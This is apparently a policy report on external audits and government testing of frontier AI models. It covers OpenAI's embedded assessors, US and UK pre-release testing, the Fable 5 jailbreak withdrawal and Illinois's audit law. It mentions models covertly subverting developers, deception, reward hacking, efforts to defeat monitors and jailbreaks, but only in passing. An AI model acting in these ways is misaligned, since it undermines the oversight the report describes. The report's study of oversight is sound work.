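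OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). It also denied abandoning its safety commitment.

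Outsiders can't tell which account is right because the evidence about what the researchers shared is confidential. Either way, the dismissals could make assessors' work harder. Assessors rely on employees to explain records and point out what is missing from them, and employees who have just seen colleagues dismissed over contacts with outsiders may keep quiet.

### Four organisations and their assignments

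On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the programme, under which assessors may get access to checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk with researchers, depending on the assignment. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

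| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | What OpenAI opens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, in two stages | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and misalignment monitoring records |
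| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals |

METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that one training run. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors, after an earlier exercise in which METR tried to defeat them.

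Of the embedded assessors, Goodfire least resembles an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug and improve training, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI's claims.

OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a separate agreement with the US government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and the value of their investigations, but sees the programme as a retreat from what Altman promised. Ahmad responded to such criticism by saying that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review.

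### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes the conditions of its access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, and may run some of their own tests. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

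OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff, but it supplies computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. Each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but it also gives OpenAI a say in who reviews it and lets it judge whether its reviewers are independent enough.

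Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these limits meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep some of the most important findings from the public. If Transluce found that an internal model often deceived its users and that OpenAI's tests had missed this, the public report could still cover only what Transluce found in released models. Yet Apollo and others argue for embedding assessors because serious risks can arise in models that the public never sees.

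The complete findings, including those about internal models, go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can raise disputes about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives, and then directly with the committee. The committee is outside OpenAI's management but still part of its governance, and the terms do not provide for sending the unredacted report to a regulator.

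In its final report, Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Reporting against a common standard would help readers compare this pilot with other reviews, whose terms have so far varied with each negotiation. It would also make limited access harder to overlook, though it can't widen the access a developer grants. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

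### What employees may tell Apollo

Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewarded and another on testing, internal use and detectability. Each will describe its methods and limitations, including questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

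Under a special rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if the company confirms the information in an official statement or Apollo establishes it independently. An engineer might mention, for example, that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. Without access to those records, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions, but could not report the gap.

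The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong, especially about other teams' work, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer that others can later check. But it works poorly for information the company would rather not confirm, which is often what an auditor most needs from staff.

Apollo also needs OpenAI's approval to talk to employees, and NPR reports that OpenAI has pre-approved some of them. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. A worried employee who isn't pre-approved therefore can't speak to Apollo in depth without the company learning of the contact. After the October dismissals, few may be willing to take that risk. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't pre-approved.

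Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She values interviews because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. Access to Slack would serve a similar purpose, since messages staff wrote at the time may contradict a later official account. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

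Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the deal. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and was using that freedom within three weeks of the announcement.

### The quarrel over Apollo's scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, contrasts this with OpenAI's announcement, which had promised access to models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers.

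Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

The two statements may be compatible, since Meinke wrote about the full scope and Chen about initial access. OpenAI had announced a two-stage assessment, and it could have planned to open one part of one training run first and more later. But its published list of what Apollo would receive for the first stage already mentioned models in the plural and included monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke has described the offer correctly, it is narrower than that list.

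A scope that narrow would leave most of the four claims Apollo was to assess untested. From one part of one model's training, Apollo could learn whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether other parts did. It would also learn almost nothing about how models had behaved while OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion in a memo, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale also judged that OpenAI was offering less than it had announced in November, and that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's promise.

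EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway and called the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. Signing gave Apollo some access and the right to describe the limits. It also let OpenAI name Apollo as an assessor before anyone knew how much Apollo would see.

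The outcome also matters for regulation. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that it points to hosted outside assessors as the alternative. That argument depends on the assessors seeing enough to reach a conclusion. The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

### Does embedding breed loyalty?

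People who work beside a company's staff for months may start to see its problems as the staff see them. The assessors also have reasons to avoid offending OpenAI, which chooses the organisations, approves individual assessors (at least in Transluce's case), and rules on requests for more access. Transluce could also lose the prospect of a deeper assessment in 2027 if its relations with OpenAI worsened. Gyges raised similar doubts about METR's social ties to AI companies. Apollo has close ties to OpenAI too. The two have done several joint studies, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

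According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire cares about its independence. Still, outsiders may doubt that Goodfire can assess OpenAI impartially after OpenAI considered buying it.

Some rules offer protection against capture. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one motive for leniency, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo also criticised OpenAI in public while the company was still deciding how much Apollo could see, which is further evidence against capture. Chen's irritated reply shows that such criticism has consequences. But complaining about access is different from reporting that a model is dangerous,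 and neither Apollo nor Transluce has yet published findings from its pilot.

Keeping assessors at a distance would reduce the risk that they become loyal to the company, but they would have to rely on what it sends them. METR's October review of Anthropic, which drew only on the company's own risk report, shows how little an outsider can verify that way. Embedding assessors therefore seems worth the risk if they have broad access. With narrow access, they may grow close to the staff without learning much more than a distant reviewer would.

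### Releases do not wait for the assessors

Neither Transluce's list of terms nor the descriptions Mowshowitz quotes of the other assignments require OpenAI to delay a release until the assessors report their findings. OpenAI may train, use and release models while the assessors work. Apollo's assignment lasts four months, slightly longer than the estimated gap between major releases, so OpenAI could well release a new model before Apollo finishes.

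Giving the company time to fix problems can delay publication further. Security researchers commonly allow such a period so that attackers don't learn of a weakness before it is fixed. But if the model is already on the market, customers keep using it during that time without knowing what the assessors found.

The Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a release, so a serious finding could still stop one. But the published terms do not require the committee to act on a finding or to explain a decision not to. If OpenAI's limits keep an assessor from reaching a conclusion, the assessor can say so publicly, but OpenAI can still release the model. Apollo had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

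According to EconoTimes, Anthropic introduced a 14-day pause in December before a newly trained frontier model can be used for research inside the company. Outside assessors could use this pause to examine the model before internal use begins, when a finding could still prevent harm, though two weeks is less time than any reviewer has needed for a thorough assessment. Anthropic would have to give them access from the first day and agree to wait if they found a serious problem.

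## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments test frontier models themselves, usually before public release. In the United States, a small Commerce Department centre runs the tests. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain set up its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. Developers take part voluntarily in both countries, and neither body can block a release. But the US government has other ways to stop one. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to switch off its newest models and persuaded OpenAI to postpone a public launch.

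### How a voluntary test works

An American test goes through five steps.

1. The developer signs an agreement with the centre. CAISI announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026.
2. The developer hands over a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed.
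3. The testers measure what the model can do in areas that affect national security. They can work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may join them. In a separate kind of test, they leave the safeguards on and try to get past them.
4. The centre shares its findings with the developer and within the government. It doesn't have to publish them.
5. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

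*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers may not have finished these models or may have built them for internal use, so the lack of a release does not show that CAISI held them back. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations tested safeguards as well as capabilities.

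Governments pay for these tests, so a developer can't punish a tester for a harsh result by hiring another one, though it can still stop providing its models.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. As such models appeared, the White House drafted an executive order to give the government early access to them. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the original draft called on developers to provide access up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) states that Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology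 leaders. The final order cut the 90 days to 30. It is unclear whether the draft would have required developers to provide access, because "called on" could describe either a request or an obligation.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark for AI models' advanced hacking abilities. A model that reaches a threshold on this benchmark is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The government may share its assessments with developers, but the public can't check why a model did or didn't qualify.

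The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The order places this period before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select, though press reports commonly describe it as the 30 days before public release. The partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no length for this second stage, so a public launch could come well over a month after the government first gets access.

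The early access is therefore useful even if the model's safeguards are excellent. If a new model can find flaws in the software that banks and power companies use, those companies benefit from a head start in repairing them. The order does not call for testers to examine the model's filters. Its benchmark covers only hacking, not whether a model can help with biological weapons or escape its developers' control.

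The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government gets no veto and that developers still control when they release their models. Several bills in Congress would make testing mandatory, but none has become law. OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

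The clause against licensing applies only to its own section, and another provision preserves any authority that departments hold under existing law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to take two models off the market.

### Fable 5 passes its tests and is withdrawn anyway

UK AISI and the US government both tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before Anthropic launched it. Together with private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to make the model help with cyberattacks and other misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic did not say how many of those hours UK AISI contributed, what lesser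 weaknesses the institute found, or what the company fixed before launch. It also did not say that it waited for either government's consent to launch the model.

Anthropic never expected the safeguards to be perfect. It knew of narrow jailbreaks, which get some information out of a model in particular circumstances. It also thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to ensure that narrow jailbreaks yielded little and that universal ones were very hard to develop. It also monitored use to catch successful attacks, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate them.

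On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a jailbreak. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, this raised fears in the White House about Chinese access to Mythos 5.

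The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said it had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. The company argued that if every developer had to recall models over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

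Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government may have had information that it did not include in the letter. Even so, the two sides applied different standards. Anthropic argued that no method broadly defeated the safeguards, while the government acted on a method that, by Anthropic's account, defeated them in one narrow way. Nobody had settled beforehand which kind of failure would justify a withdrawal, so passing the tests gave Anthropic little protection.

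Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a filter that detects risky requests and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

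CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the agency's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the order is unlikely to have rested on the judgment of the government's own testers.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released it to about 20 companies. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). In public, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government. Requiring government approval for each customer would come close to a licensing system, unlike voluntarily sharing a list of them.

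OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's treatment. But the request came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and OpenAI had good reason to fear that it would also receive an order if it refused. The company also said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

More testing followed during the preview. OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch as long as this testing raised no concerns (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI then set the public launch for 9 July. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) attributes the postponement to the US government's worries about cybersecurity.

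The US government has delayed a public release, but there is no public evidence that a finding from its own tests prompted the delay. CNN's source cited the model's advanced capabilities, which OpenAI and the administration considered "on par" with those of Mythos. OpenAI had previewed those capabilities for the government, and neither CAISI nor the NSA is known to have published a result that explains the request. In Fable's case, the reported trigger was Amazon's research, and the model was already on sale. Outsiders cannot tell whether a private or classified test result influenced either decision.

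Companies did not know which part of the government was in charge, because the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic and the White House had approached OpenAI. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that favours AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous models. But he called its handling of Fable an "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach".

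### The unpublished framework

The framework required by the June order could have replaced this improvisation with a known procedure. The White House finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

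*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official confirmed the tests would measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models, but did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests the next day.

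*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that three people familiar with the policy also said the policy would exempt open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Nobody can recall those files, so a test before release would be the government's only chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model from spreading. Testing these models may have seemed less urgent because they were less capable at the time than the best American ones.

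There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret, since developers could train their models to do well on published questions and attackers might learn which skills the government fears most. It is harder to justify secrecy about how long a review lasts, who receives the results, and what happens if the testers run out of time. The June order gives testers no right to extend the 30 days and does not require developers to wait for an unfinished test. The framework may contain a stricter rule that the public does not know about.

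### Britain has to wait its turn

British and American testers both worked on Fable 5 before its launch. By September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was the administration's policy for every new frontier model.

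Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and said the model was available only to a set of US organisations while the company worked with the government to widen access. Anthropic released the model to those organisations without a review by UK AISI, which had been unable to start one.

UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and a request from the developers' own government can override that. The institute has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, but it still couldn't test a model that nobody gave it. Anthropic's account of the Fable tests mentions no British finding that delayed the launch, and none of the institute's findings is widely known to have delayed any other release. Its private advice may still have led developers to strengthen their safeguards.

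### Whom the American testers answer to

CAISSI's own independence came into question. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

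In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, describes a centre that was already struggling. It hired and fired a director within days in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre receives $10 million a year. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

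Critics fear that political officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that access to the president's staff could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. In June the White House and the Commerce Department made the decisions about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and testers who report directly to the White House could warn it sooner. But Cairncross's office also asked companies to withhold models from the British, and the June order gives him a say in which models count as covered. If the testers report to him, they will give evidence to an official who already has a stake in how the government uses it.

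CAISI does not currently publish its results or say what it has left out. METR, by contrast, was at least able to tell readers what kinds of evidence Anthropic had redacted. Publication would let outsiders check whether politics had shaped a CAISI finding. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal road safety agency, whose researchers analyse crash tests, share the data with the public and set national standards for cars.

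## The Illinois law requiring annual audits from 2028

All the reviews described so far depended on a developer's consent. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Developers must publish the audit report with redactions, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a release because of what the auditor finds.

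### Who must hire an auditor, and when

The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Any company that trains one must publish basic information with each new model and report serious incidents. The audit requirement applies only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

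It is unclear how many companies that includes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, lists only three models above the computing threshold as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. But the list relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so the number may be higher.

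The duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Large developers must also have a safety framework from 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that week would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first report.

### The auditor's independence and access

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in AI specialists.

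The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The developer could still replace an auditor after a harsh report, because the Act sets no minimum term. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could sell the developer consulting services, or accept free use of its models as METR did at Anthropic.

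The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This is a stronger right of access than Transluce has at OpenAI, which decides on each request for more access. However, the Act does not mention staff interviews or tests of the models, and a developer could argue that "materials" means only documents and records. The developer may also require the auditor to read everything on site and forbid notes or copies, which would make it hard to compare thousands of records.

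The law does not say what happens if an auditor cannot complete an audit, and the models stay in use in the meantime. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer fails to have an audit performed, and might argue that an audit without the required access does not count. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so readers may be able to see what is missing.

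### Which duties the audit covers

Law firms' summaries differ on what the auditor must check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits the audit to the Act's "framework requirements", and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* limits it to the developer's own safety framework.

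The text is closest to Morrison Foerster's reading. It requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, which is headed "Frontier AI framework". Where the Illinois General Assembly meant the whole law, it wrote "this Act", even within the same subsection. Section 10 contains more than the duty to follow a framework, however. A large developer must also:

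- publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model;
- send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

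The law's duties on incident reports, registration and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit need not cover them. Because the framework must include a plan for responding to incidents, an auditor would check whether the developer followed that plan, but would not have to check whether the developer reported an incident to the state within the required 72 hours.

One passage, in section 17, supports a broader reading. It lets a developer follow an equivalent federal regime instead, provided that regime includes audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting that are at least "substantially equivalent" to those in Illinois. This suggests that some drafters expected the Illinois audit to cover incident reports too, but a court would probably give more weight to the sentence that creates the audit duty. Congress has not yet passed a law that could serve as the federal substitute.

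The scope matters most for internal deployment, because the summaries of internal risk fall within the audit, unlike those in California and New York.

### From a bad finding to a fine

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each model can help make biological weapons before putting it into wide internal use. The auditor finds that staff used two models for a month without the test. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with section 10 and describe each material deviation and the reasons for it. The auditor may also recommend improvements. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, and disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest.

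The developer receives the report first. The auditor has no duty to warn the state, and the developer's confidentiality terms might forbid the auditor from doing so. The Act protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report violations, but that protection does not mention auditors.

Within 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. California's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*,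 has almost identical wording.

The Act does not let developers redact material because it is embarrassing, but the state would find it hard to catch a developer that redacted too much, because the Act guarantees the attorney general only a redacted version of the report on request. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one another way, perhaps during a lawsuit.

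A bad audit result does not bring a penalty by itself. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and would have to prove that the developer broke its own framework, using the audit as evidence. The fine depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Act does not require a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it hasn't, but a company that leaves a breach uncorrected risks the higher fine.

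The Act provides only for civil penalties and does not authorise a court to halt a deployment. Section 30 preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could ask for an injunction if the same conduct also broke, for example, a law against deceiving consumers, but would have to establish that violation separately.

From January 2027, the Act will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company's offices, owners and contacts, and no safety review precedes it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

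### A standard the company writes itself

In Illinois, the auditor will compare much of a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, whereas a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with standards that the company did not write. The Act lists ten topics that the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased models. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. It decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how good a safeguard must be.

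A weak framework is therefore easy to follow. One company might promise not to release a model until two outside teams have each spent four weeks trying to break its safeguards, while another might promise to consider outside testing where appropriate. If the first company's second team stops after three weeks, the auditor has to report a deviation, but the second company could release a model with no outside testing and still pass. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the law, quotes a real commitment of this kind, "we may also solicit external expert input", and concludes that nobody can meaningfully audit it.

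The fines could make this worse, because each precise promise gives a company another way to incur one. A developer can also drop an inconvenient promise. It must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's agreement. Anthropic made this kind of change when it removed its commitments to slow or stop.

Some parts of the Act limit the problem, although none of them lets an auditor fail a company because its safeguards are too weak. The ban on misleading statements covers what a company claims about catastrophic risk, whatever its framework contains. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so better standards could give auditors more to check. Because frameworks are public, critics can compare them and point out the vague ones.

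### What California and New York left out

Legislators in California and New York considered audits and then removed them. California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stronger than the Illinois law. It would have required yearly independent audits from 2026 and let the attorney general see the unredacted report, according to the official summary on LegiPlex, a legislation database. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Auditors would have checked compliance with the bill's safety provisions, so they would have had a legal standard to apply besides the company's own promises, although people would surely have disagreed about what risk was unreasonable.

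Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully before they began training it. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, ten times the limits in Illinois. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

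Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe its approach as "evidence-generating transparency measures". The law requires developers to publish frameworks, follow them, and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the bill still required audits. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, as in Illinois, and the audits would have begun after a delay to let an auditing industry grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote.

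New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also required audits, but according to CSIS that requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text.

| Law | Status | Yearly outside audit | Usual deadline for incident reports | Ban on releasing a dangerous model |
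|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Yes | 72 hours | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No; removed in 2025 | 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed December 2025 | No; removed | 72 hours | No; removed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, from 2028 | 72 hours | No |

Without an audit, a state has few ways to learn that a developer has broken its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will require an audit every year, whether or not anyone has complained.

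### Is the audit premature?

Three technology industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois bill. They argued that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Both already publish safety frameworks, so complying may be easier for them than for a competitor that has written little down.

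The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a guaranteed market will encourage auditors to develop their methods. It also points out that the audit is modest. Checking whether a company ran a test it had promised does not require agreement on how safe a model should be. The industry's objection would be stronger if Illinois had required auditors to judge whether safeguards are adequate. But the Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for AI. The European Union has some experience of starting audits before standards are settled, from its yearly audits of large online platforms.

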